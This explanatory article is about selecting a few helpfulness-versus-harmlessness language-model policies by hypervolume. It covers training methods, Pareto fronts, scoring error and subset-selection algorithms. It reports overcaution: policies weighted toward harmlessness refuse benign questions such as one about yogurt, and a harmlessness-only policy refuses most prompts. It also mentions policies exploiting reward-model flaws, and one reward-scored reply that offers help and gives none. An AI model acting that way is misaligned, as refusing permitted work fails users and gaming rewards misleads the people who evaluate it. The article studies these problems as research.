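# Choosing a few policies by hypervolume to show the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

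## The trade-off between helpful and harmless policies, and why only a few can be shown

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots. After the main training, developers adjust these models so that people will judge their replies good. Two of the qualities they aim for are helpfulness, which means giving users what they asked for, and harmlessness, which means not contributing to injury, crime or abuse. Developers can balance the two in many ways, and each balance produces a model that behaves somewhat differently. Hypervolume selection is a method for picking a few of these models to show to the people who must choose one. The developer plots every model on a chart of helpfulness against harmlessness and picks the few that together cover the largest area.

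Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a language model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" at three settings. With all the emphasis on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. With the emphasis split evenly, it gave much the same list and added advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the emphasis on harmlessness, it replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question," which can do no harm but is no use to someone planning a hunting trip.

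A policy is one version of a language model, seen as a rule that turns prompts into responses. The three settings count as three policies, although Lee and colleagues got all of them from a single model by writing the wanted balance into the prompt. The older method is to train a separate copy of the model for each balance. Either way, training needs numbers to work with, and these come from reward models. A reward model is a model trained on human judgements that gives a response a numerical score, here one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The reward weights are the numbers, adding up to one, that say how much each score counts during training. If helpfulness has weight $w$, training pushes the policy towards responses with a high value of

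$$w \cdot \text{helpfulness} + (1-w) \cdot \text{harmlessness}.$$

The policy's own two scores are averages over many prompts.

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) gives such scores for a more harmful prompt, a request for help with hacking a computer network. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With full weight on helpfulness, the response scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. With equal weights, the response was a refusal that directed the user to legitimate security resources, and it scored 0.65 and 0.74. With full weight on safety, it was a bare refusal that scored 0.30 and 0.79. Moving from the second response to the third seems a poor trade, since it loses 0.35 in helpfulness and gains 0.05 in safety. But someone who cares only about safety would still choose the third, and the scores alone are not enough to prove that choice wrong.

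The scores can rule some policies out. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. None of the three responses to the hacking prompt dominates another, because each gain on one score comes with a loss on the other. But a policy with average scores of 0.65 and 0.74 beats one with 0.60 and 0.70 under any weighting, so a developer could drop the second without asking anyone which score matters more. The Pareto front is the set of score pairs of the policies that no other policy dominates. Dropping the other policies is safe only to the extent that the reward models measure the right things. Kong and colleagues warn that these models have biases and that a policy can learn to exploit them.

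Training also doesn't always produce a long front. When Lee and colleagues trained for summaries that were both good and faithful to the original post, many of their settings produced dominated policies. The two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off between them.

### Choosing before training or after it

The simplest way to get one policy is to fix the reward weights first and train once. Researchers in multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several conflicting goals, call this an a-priori choice. It makes sense when someone knows the weights. For example, if the two goals were goods for sale, their market prices would serve as the weights.

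For most goals nobody has such prices. Instead, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), an engineer tends to guess some weights, train, look at the behaviour, and repeat with new weights until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind, since the search ends at the first acceptable policy and a much better one may lie among the weights that nobody tried. They also object that an engineer who picks the weights is guessing at the preferences of the people the decision belongs to, which they think is too much to leave to engineers when the decision matters.

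Guessing the right weights is hard because weights do not translate simply into behaviour. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, imagine a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets a policy that behaves quite differently from what the user intended. In an actual test with the prompt "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", they found that equal weights gave nearly the same response as putting all the weight on one of the two scores, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave a response unlike either extreme. Someone who tried only the two extremes and equal weights would have missed this third behaviour.

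The alternative, called a-posteriori choice, is to train many policies with different weights and choose after seeing the results. Hayes and colleagues call one version of this the decision support scenario, in which preferences are unknown or hard to state, so a user looks at a set of policies and selects one. In their example, farmers downstream of a reservoir want the operator to store water in winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood. Writing a formula for everyone's preferences would be nearly impossible, but a local council can still compare several operating plans and choose one.

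Choosing afterwards takes more training. Lee and colleagues trained eleven separate policies, one for each step of 0.1 in the weights, using a small model with seven billion parameters. This took 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), or a little over nine per policy. Their single model that takes the weights from the prompt needed only 8.95 GPU hours and produced a front at least as good. So the candidate policies, from which someone will pick the few to show, need not take much compute to produce any more. But this makes the next problem worse, because there can be any number of candidates.

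### Why the slate has to be short

Eleven policies make 55 pairs to compare. If the developer adds a third score, say for humour, the same steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations of weights and 2,145 pairs. Nobody would compare every pair, but people do have to see each policy on a good range of prompts, since a policy's reply about hunting is little guide to how it handles a question on medication. Boehmer and Wittmann (2026), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, consider it "cognitively infeasible" for a decision maker to process a large Pareto front. They propose computing a subset of fixed size and showing only that. They call this subset a slate, which here means the few policies picked from the candidates and shown to the people who choose.

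Offering more policies also costs more. Before anyone can responsibly offer a policy, people have to review its responses and try to provoke bad ones (red-teaming), and Kim and colleagues point out that doing this for every candidate is expensive. Keeping a model running for users costs money too. Anthropic wrote in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that it cannot keep all its old models available because the cost "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". That statement is about whole models open to the public, so it is a weaker argument for a small slate if the slate exists only until a committee has chosen. It applies fully if the provider means to keep every policy on the slate in service so that different users can have different ones.

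A model that takes the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from the prompt avoids most of the serving cost, since one copy can handle every setting. But people still have to compare the settings. Kim and colleagues note that a short catalogue of settings is useful even then, both for the provider, who has to check what the settings do, and for users who cannot say which weights they want.

### Hypervolume

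A short slate leaves out most of the candidates, so the developer needs some measure of how much of the trade-off the slate still covers. One such measure is the hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one policy in a set matches or beats. This area is measured from a reference point, a poor pair of scores that serves as the corner of the chart. With more than two scores, the area becomes a volume, hence the name. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020), researchers first proposed it for grading optimization algorithms and called it the "size of the space covered".

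Write $x_i$ for the helpfulness of policy $i$, $y_i$ for its harmlessness, and $(r_1, r_2)$ for the reference point. The hypervolume of a set $S$ of policies is

$$H(S) = \text{area}\,\{(u,v) : u \ge r_1,\ v \ge r_2,\ \text{and } u \le x_i,\ v \le y_i \text{ for some } i \in S\}.$$

For a single policy that is better than the reference point on both scores, the region is a rectangle with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the policy's scores. For several such policies it is everything that at least one of the rectangles covers:

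$$H(S) = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{i \in S}\, [r_1, x_i] \times [r_2, y_i]\Big).$$

In an invented example, five policies have (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of A (0.1, 0.9), B (0.3, 0.7), C (0.5, 0.5), D (0.7, 0.3) and E (0.9, 0.1). The reference point is (0, 0). None of the five dominates another. The scores are evenly spaced along a straight line to keep the arithmetic easy, but the scores of real policies are unlikely to line up like this.

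A's rectangle has an area of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and C's has an area of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They overlap in a patch 0.1 wide and 0.5 high, which has an area of 0.05. The union counts this patch only once, so the hypervolume of the pair is 0.09 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.29. The same method works for all five policies, but it needs a term for every combination of them, 31 in all. It is quicker to sort the policies from least to most helpful and cut the region into vertical strips. Each strip runs from one policy's helpfulness to the next policy's, and its height is the next policy's harmlessness, because that policy has the tallest rectangle covering the strip.

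| Helpfulness from | to | Policy that sets the height | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | A | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | B | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | C | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | D | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | E | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |

The areas add up to 0.41. The five full rectangles would add up to 0.85, so more than half of that total is overlap. Because both scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is (0, 0), 0.41 is also the share of score pairs in the unit square that at least one of the five policies matches or beats on both scores.

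Suppose we add a sixth policy with scores (0.4, 0.4). C dominates it, so its rectangle lies inside C's and the hypervolume stays at 0.41. If the sixth policy scored (0.4, 0.65) instead, no policy would dominate it, and it would raise the height of the strip between 0.3 and 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.65, adding 0.015 to the hypervolume. In general, a dominated policy adds nothing, and a new policy on the front adds something as long as both its scores exceed the reference point. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this strict agreement with dominance as the hypervolume's main theoretical attraction, and they know of no other measure of set quality that has it, apart from the hypervolume's variants.

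A developer who can show only $k$ policies can look for the slate of $k$ policies with the largest hypervolume, either by an exact search or by adding one policy at a time. The people concerned may have wanted a different slate, since nothing in the hypervolume formula refers to them.

### Two literatures that seldom meet

The selection theory comes from multi-objective optimization, and the policies come from language-model alignment. Showing people a few options chosen by hypervolume is well established in optimization. In *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization*, Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) look for the set of $K$ policies with the largest hypervolume so that a human decision maker can pick one. Their motivating example is a film recommender that alternates between showing too many new releases and too many classics, and they tested the method on standard optimization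 benchmarks. *PrototypeNAS* (2026) applies the same kind of selection to small neural networks for microcontrollers, so that engineers don't have to train and compare a large Pareto set.

The closest work in alignment is *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024). They describe their method as the first a-posteriori method for aligning language models. It jointly trains a few policies, five by default, to maximize their combined hypervolume, whereas we would pick five from an existing pool. They compared the resulting fronts but did not ask anyone to choose from them. Kong and colleagues do pick from a pool by hypervolume, but they use the picks to decide which candidates survive each round of training. After training, a formula selects the policy that fits a stated preference, so nobody is shown a set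 of policies to choose from.

Kim and colleagues build small portfolios of language models for people to inspect. They guarantee that each portfolio contains a nearly optimal policy for every choice of weights, but they don't use hypervolume. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) offers similar portfolios for reinforcement learning in general, for decisions with several stakeholders (people or groups who choose the policy or are affected by the choice). Little published work joins the two fields, and none of these groups has used hypervolume to pick a set of trained language models and then watched people choose from it.

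## Training and scoring the candidate policies

The candidate policies usually start from the same model and differ in the reward weights used to train them. Because a policy can learn to exploit flaws in the reward models, developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ for the starting model, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. In the form that Mukherjee and colleagues give, training looks for the parameters that maximize

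$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w\, r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_2(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

The average covers the training prompts and the responses that the policy generates. The penalty grows when the policy gives a response far more often than the starting model would, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If training reached the exact optimum, it would multiply each response's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s is the response's weighted score, and rescale the results to add up to one. Lee and colleagues used $\beta = 0.2$. At that value, scoring 0.2 higher than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by about 2.7, and scoring a full point higher multiplies it by about 150. A large $\beta$ keeps all the candidates close to the starting model and therefore to one another, which shortens the front.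 A small $\beta$ lets them spread out but leaves more room for exploiting flaws in the reward models.

### Ways to get many policies

The most direct way to produce the candidates is to train a separate policy for each weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness, so that each policy is optimized for its own trade-off. This also takes the most compute, and evenly spaced weights can still produce near-duplicate policies.

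A cheaper way, known as rewarded soups, is to train one specialist for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and then average their parameters:

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Both specialists must have the same architecture and the same starting point. Training them doesn't ensure that their averages are good policies, and often they aren't. When Kong and colleagues merged specialists in proportion to the user's weights on a summarization task, they lost up to 24.7% of the value they could have got from better proportions. This doesn't matter much to a developer who only wants a pool of candidates, because it takes no further training to make a hundred averages, score them all and discard most of them.

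A variant called Bone Soups trains the specialists on skewed mixtures of the two scores instead of on one score each. It usually does better, but Lee and colleagues found that its front collapsed at some settings of the skew, including the one its inventors had recommended.

Developers can also mix the specialists' outputs instead of their parameters. At each step of a response, both models compute probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and the program blends the two sets using the reward weights. The specialists need to share only a vocabulary, but both must run at every step.

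The remaining methods train a single model and put the desired trade-off in the prompt. In rewards-in-context (RiC), the developer labels each training response with its reward scores and trains the model to reproduce the response when given those scores. After training, a user can request scores as high as possible. A fixed rule converts reward weights into requested scores. With two scores, any score with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest value in the data as its target, and the other target falls in proportion to its weight. Weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness therefore set the helpfulness target to its maximum and the harmlessness target halfway between its lowest and highest values. Lee and colleagues put the weights directly in the prompt and train by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones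 more likely.

Their cost comparison, which used BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, also covers rewarded soups and RiC:

| Method | What the developer trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run per weight | Eleven policies | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Two specialists | 18.53 |
| Target scores in the prompt (RiC) | One model, in several stages | 20.12 |
| Weights in the prompt (Lee and colleagues) | One model, in one stage | 8.95 |

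### Results since 2025

Training improves a score by following its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the score fastest. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. An older method, multiple-gradient descent, looks for the shortest mixture of the two gradients. Unless its length is zero, a small step along this mixture raises both scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that the shorter gradient dominates the mixture and often belongs to the score with less room to improve. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length or squared length, so that the score with more room to improve gets more of the update.

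The candidate policies were trained from Mistral-7B, an open model, and scored on 8,210 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores have no fixed range, and higher is better.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
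| Safe RLHF (helpfulness under a limit on harm) | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL (weights adjusted during training) | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both GAPO policies dominate the starting model, Safe RLHF, Fast RL and multiple-gradient descent. Neither GAPO policy dominates the other or either of the two policies trained for a single score. The policy trained only for harmlessness scores 13.05 on harmlessness because it refuses most prompts.

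GAPO rescales gradients and produces one balanced policy, but a slate needs several. Li and colleagues also made a version that takes reward weights and trained it at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This version mostly beat ordinary weighted training at 0.4 and 0.6 but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8, so ordinary weighted training is still a reasonable source of candidates near the ends of the front. Both methods produced fronts that completely dominated the front from rewarded soups.

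Computing a full gradient for every score takes a lot of computation in a large model, and Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids computing a gradient for each score with a method called PAMA. PAMA uses advantages, which measure how much better than expected a response did on each score. It sets negative advantages to zero and then combines the advantages with a formula that reduces to taking the smallest one. A response therefore counts in training only to the extent that it did better than expected on every score. Combining the advantages this way takes almost no computation.

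We can learn little about helpfulness from PAMA's results, because He and Maghsudi trained a seven-billion-parameter model for harmlessness and response length, and a long response can be useless. Harmlessness rose steadily under PAMA and levelled off at a lower level under fixed weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) later compared PAMA with fixed, equal weights on accuracy, clarity and response length, where shorter was better, and PAMA did worse on all three. It averaged an accuracy of 0.360 and a length of 1,936, while fixed weights averaged 0.832 and 687. Its clarity was also lower, at 0.385 against 0.935.

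Lee and colleagues did test helpfulness against harmlessness. A model that reads the weights from its prompt has to practise on some weights, and earlier methods drew these from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues add an adversary that keeps shifting the distribution towards the weights at which the model currently does worst. In symbols, they look for

$$\max_\theta \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\alpha}\big[J_w(\theta)\big],$$

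where $J_w(\theta)$ is the model's average weighted score when the prompt gives the weights $w$, and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the distribution $p_\alpha$ from which the weights come. On BeaverTails, over five random seeds, their front had a hypervolume of 10.59 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Bone Soups came next with 9.48, followed by rewarded soups with 8.79 and RiC with 6.60. At the weights where each method did worst, their weighted score was 0.76 and the next best was 0.41.

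The adversary may not account for most of the improvement. On another set of helpful and harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions and found only a modest loss, although the loss was much larger when they traded helpfulness against humour. But it seems important to keep the range of practice weights wide. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots whose training data recorded the trade-off the robot had achieved as if it were the one requested. This hurt performance in 19 of 36 settings because the robots trained on a small range of trade-offs.

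### What weighted sums miss

Most of these methods maximize a weighted sum of the scores, and some good policies do not maximize any weighted sum. Take A (0.1, 0.9) and E (0.9, 0.1) from the earlier example and add a policy M with scores (0.4, 0.4). Neither A nor E dominates M. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted sums are

$$A:\; 0.9 - 0.8w, \qquad M:\; 0.4, \qquad E:\; 0.1 + 0.8w.$$

At $w = 0.5$, A and E both score 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores higher. M scores 0.4 at every weight, so it is never the best of the three. But adding M to A and E raises the hypervolume from 0.17 to 0.26. Selection by hypervolume would therefore strongly favor M, even though weighted training will never optimize for it.

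On the chart, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available policy. Where the front bulges outwards, the line can touch each point last if it has the right slope. Where the front curves inwards, a policy on one side or the other always has a higher sum, so maximizing the sum never selects the policies in between. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ParetoHqD* that if the whole front curves inwards, a weighted sum can find only its two endpoints.

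Inward curves disappear if policies may be mixed at random. Tossing a coin before each conversation to decide between A and E gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate M's scores. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) accepts the mathematics but observes that people often prefer policies without such randomness, for safety and accountability. A committee that wants a moderately cautious assistant probably doesn't want one that is reckless in half of its conversations. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so in theory a single model could imitate the coin toss, but Lee and colleagues call it an idealization to assume that any one trained model can represent all such mixtures.

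It is less clear how much real fronts of helpfulness and harmlessness curve inwards. Kong and colleagues designed their method to reach regions that curve inwards, and they report an improvement of about 20% on a measure that can favour policies there. But their method also blends the specialists differently for each prompt and layer, so the gain may have other causes.

We can find M by setting a minimum for one score. If we ask for the most helpful policy with a harmlessness of at least 0.3, E fails the condition and M beats A. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models with adjustable minimums of this kind, and reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters dominated the baselines. Röpke and colleagues search more systematically. They look for a policy that beats a chosen point on every score, use the result to rule out parts of the chart, and then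 search the gap where a new policy could add the most hypervolume. With a good enough solver for each step, they can guarantee that every point on the front is within a set distance of a policy they have found. Such a solver is hard to get for language models. A developer can more easily add policies from a few runs with minimum levels to a pool from weighted training, and use the scores to choose which candidates to keep.

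### Training the few policies jointly

A developer could also train only the policies to be shown, instead of choosing them from a pool. Mukherjee and colleagues do this with HaM (hypervolume maximization method), published in December 2024.

HaM does not generate responses during its basic training. It starts from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, with reward scores between 0 and 1, and measures how likely each policy is to give the high-scoring responses. For score $j$ and a policy with parameters $\theta$, the measure is

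$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_j(x,y)\, \log p(y \mid x; \theta) \,\big].$$

Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero and can be hugely negative, so HaM rescales the result to a number $q_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$q_j(\theta) = \max\{\,0,\; 1 + \mathcal{L}_j(\theta)/z\,\}.$$

The developer chooses $z$. If $z$ is 100, a value of −20 becomes 0.8, and anything below −100 becomes 0. Each policy now has two numbers, which define a rectangle as before, and HaM changes all the policies at once to enlarge the area that the rectangles cover together. For $K$ policies and $J$ scores, the formula is

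$$\sum_{G} (-1)^{|G|+1} \prod_{j} \min_{k \in G} q_j(\theta_k),$$

where $G$ runs over every non-empty group of policies and $j$ over the scores. The formula adds the single rectangles, subtracts the overlap of each pair, adds back the overlap of each group of three, and so on. There are $2^K - 1$ groups, so the 31 terms for five policies become more than a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random approximation for larger $K$ but did not need it. With only two scores, cutting the region into strips would also avoid the problem.

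Five separate language models would use a lot of memory, so the policies share every layer of one network except the last. Each policy has its own last layer, or head, which turns the network's summary of the text so far into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. If the full model has $m$ parameters, of which $h$ are in the head, then $K$ policies need $m + (K-1)h$ parameters instead of $Km$.

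The method's theoretical support is limited because the known guarantee for greedy selection does not cover gradient ascent. Mukherjee and colleagues note that hypervolume is submodular, meaning that a new policy adds no more hypervolume to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. They infer that greedy algorithms "such as gradient ascent" should work well. But the guarantee applies to adding whole policies, one at a time, from a fixed pool, whereas gradient ascent makes small changes to the parameters of all the policies together and can get stuck. For example, if one policy's rectangle lies strictly inside another's, a small improvement to the inner one leaves the total area unchanged, so the gradient for its head is zero.

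Mukherjee and colleagues ran the helpfulness and harmlessness test on OPT, an older family of open models, with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained five HaM policies on 5,000 prompts and compared them with RiC and with five policies trained on weighted sums. On the smaller model, HaM's front dominated RiC's, meaning that for each point on RiC's front some point on HaM's was better. RiC's front dominated the one from weighted sums. On the larger model, HaM's front dominated only the one from weighted sums. When they trained the smaller model further on newly generated responses, no method's front dominated another's.

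Two reward models produced all the scores, which can be higher than a response deserves. For example, when a test prompt asked how to reach Kim Kardashian, the HaM policy on the helpful side replied "Sure, I'm willing to try," but gave no way of reaching her.

Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each policy on each cluster, rather than one average per policy, so a point can lie far out because its prompts were easy. They left out rewarded soups, saying that earlier work had shown RiC to be better. But in a later test by Lee and colleagues, with a different model and different prompts, RiC had a much smaller hypervolume than rewarded soups. HaM's wins over RiC therefore don't show that HaM would beat a pool of averaged specialists.

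Kong and colleagues' evolutionary method is the closest successor. Its candidates are small networks that control how frozen specialist models are blended, and it picks the survivors of each round one by one, which is greedy selection in the strict sense. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* uses hypervolume to adjust the reward weights while a single model trains. With weights that favoured accuracy, this raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and made responses shorter and clearer, but with balanced weights accuracy fell to 0.825.

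### Scoring the candidates

To score the candidates fairly, the developer should have every policy answer the same set of prompts, none of which appeared in training. If the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is $0.25/\sqrt{n}$. An error bar of two standard errors each way is then about ±0.035 for 200 prompts and ±0.005 for 10,000. The spread over random seeds that Lee and colleagues report is useful for comparing training methods, but to choose among policies that already exist, the developer needs the error from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses.

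The developer can then drop the dominated policies, unless the gaps in their scores are small enough to be noise. The earlier pair scored (0.65, 0.74) and (0.60, 0.70), so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.04. If each average comes from 200 prompts and the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is 0.025. The gaps are 2 and 1.6 times that, so the order could be wrong on at least one score. Scoring both policies on the same prompts usually reduces the standard error, because a hard prompt lowers both averages and the difference varies less. If the order is still in doubt, it is safer to keep both policies until tests on more prompts make it clear.

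The choice of prompts also affects which policies are on the front. In the table of GAPO results, no policy dominates the one trained only for helpfulness. But Li and colleagues also scored the same policies on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 6,240 prompts for helpfulness and 2,312 for harmlessness. There, the policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 for helpfulness and −5.02 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 12.56 and 9.82. A developer who used only HH-RLHF would have discarded the helpfulness policy, even though it is on the front for the prompts in the table.

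### Error in the hypervolume

Errors in the scores carry over to the hypervolume. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on this error for HaM, which estimates its likelihoods from small batches of $B$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they state, the estimated hypervolume differs from the true one by at most

$$JK \sqrt{\frac{\log(JK/\delta)}{2B}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that all scores lie between 0 and 1, so changing one score by $\varepsilon$ changes the hypervolume by at most $\varepsilon$. Errors in all $JK$ scores together therefore change it by at most the sum of their sizes. A standard inequality then limits how far an average of $B$ independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. The same argument works for average reward scores if they are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the prompts are independent draws.

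For two scores, five policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\log 200 \approx 5.3$. With 200 prompts, the bound is

$$10 \times \sqrt{5.3/400} \approx 1.15.$$

A bound of 1.15 rules out nothing, because the hypervolume lies between 0 and 1. The bound falls to about 0.16 with 10,000 prompts, and reaching 0.05 takes more than 100,000. For the batches of 8 that Mukherjee and colleagues used in training, the bound is 5.75. These figures are slightly too low because the proof omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm that covers errors in both directions. Including it raises 1.15 to 1.22 and 0.16 to 0.17.

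The bound can be made much tighter. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the region can grow or shrink by at most a strip of width $\varepsilon$ along each axis, regardless of the number of policies. With two scores, the hypervolume error is at most $2\varepsilon$, or about 0.24 for 200 prompts and 0.035 for 10,000. Even 0.035 is more than twice the 0.015 that the policy at (0.4, 0.65) added in the earlier example.

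These are worst-case figures. The usual error is smaller, and the bootstrap estimates it more realistically. A thousand times, the developer draws a new set of prompts at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes all the scores and the hypervolume. Repeating the selection each time also shows how often each policy makes the slate.

### Rescoring the slate

Random errors in the scores can inflate the hypervolume instead of canceling out. Suppose two policies are identical, with true scores of (0.5, 0.5). Their true hypervolume is 0.25. If their measured scores are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), the measured hypervolume is 0.269, and the policies appear to show a small trade-off.

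Selection makes this worse because it favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If ten policies are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.018, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 0.027 better than it is. The effect grows with the number of candidates, so a method that produces hundreds of them with little compute also requires more careful scoring.

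To keep luck in the selection from inflating the reported scores, the developer should set some prompts aside, choose the slate without them, and then score the chosen policies on them. Stakeholders should see these fresh scores. The developer should not use them to choose again, since that would again favor policies that scored well by luck. If a policy on the slate turns out to be dominated and needs replacing, the new slate should be scored on another set of unused prompts.

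Kong and colleagues score every candidate on new prompts in each round of training. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance that an inferior candidate survives by luck alone shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The proof applies only when the new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones.

Fresh prompts can't correct a reward model's consistent errors. Lee and colleagues found that policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another that was kept out of training gave them low scores. When they rescored every method's existing responses with the reward models kept out of training, their own front stayed ahead, but RiC's fell far behind. A developer can run the same check on a slate without generating new responses,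 and should read the replies of any policy whose place on the front depends on which reward model scores it.

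## Selecting the slate: exact search and the greedy algorithm

Once the candidates have scores, the developer has $n$ policies to choose from and room for $k$ on the slate. The aim is to find the $k$ policies with the largest joint hypervolume:

$$\max_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\},\ |S| = k} H(S).$$

Researchers in optimization call this the hypervolume subset selection problem. With a small pool, a computer can try every slate. Eleven candidates give 462 slates of five. But a hundred averaged specialists give about 75 million, and a thousand give about 8 trillion, so a large pool needs a faster method.

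### An exact method for two scores

We leave out any candidate that another candidate dominates and number the rest from least to most helpful, so harmlessness falls as helpfulness rises. As before, policy $j$ has helpfulness $x_j$ and harmlessness $y_j$, and the reference point is $(r_x, r_y)$.

Suppose the most helpful policy on a slate is $i$, and we add a more helpful policy $j$. Because $j$ is less harmless than everything else on the slate, it covers nothing new to the left of $i$. It adds one strip to the right of $i$, with width $x_j - x_i$ and height $y_j - r_y$. The strip's area depends on $i$ but not on the rest of the slate, so we can build the best slates of $m$ policies from the best slates of $m-1$.

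Let $T(j,m)$ be the largest hypervolume of any $m$ policies of which $j$ is the most helpful. For a single policy it is the area of one rectangle:

$$T(j,1) = (x_j - r_x)(y_j - r_y).$$

For more policies, we try every possible left-hand neighbour $i$ and keep the best:

$$T(j,m) = \max_{i<j}\ \big[\,T(i,m-1) + (x_j - x_i)(y_j - r_y)\,\big].$$

The best hypervolume for a slate of $k$ policies is the largest $T(j,k)$ over all $j$. If the program also stores which $i$ gave each maximum, it can recover the slate by working backwards from the best $j$.

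For the five policies from the earlier example, with the reference point at (0, 0), the values are:

| Most helpful policy | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 | | | | |
| B (0.3, 0.7) | 0.21 | 0.23 | | | |
| C (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | | |
| D (0.7, 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | |
| E (0.9, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

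To fill in the entry for D with two policies, we compare three neighbours. A gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.27, B gives 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.33, and C gives 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.31. B is the best neighbour, so the entry is 0.33. No other entry in that column is higher, so the best slate of two is B and D.

The time this takes grows in proportion to $kn^2$. For a slate of five from a thousand candidates, it comes to about two million small sums, which a laptop does in about a second or less. There is also a shortcut. If $h = y_j - r_y$ is the height of the new strip, the quantity in brackets equals

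$$\big[\,T(i,m-1) - x_i h\,\big] + x_j h.$$

The last term is the same for every $i$, and the rest is a straight line in $h$. The program can therefore keep only the lines that are highest at some value of $h$ and move along them, instead of trying every neighbour. According to the survey by Guerreiro and colleagues, an algorithm from 2014 uses straight lines in this way, and with later refinements its running time grows as $k(n-k) + n \log n$, where the $n \log n$ term comes from sorting.

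Either version takes almost no compute compared with training, which took Lee and colleagues more than nine GPU hours for each policy. With two scores, there is no need to approximate the answer to save time, and Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that greedy algorithms are useful in this case.

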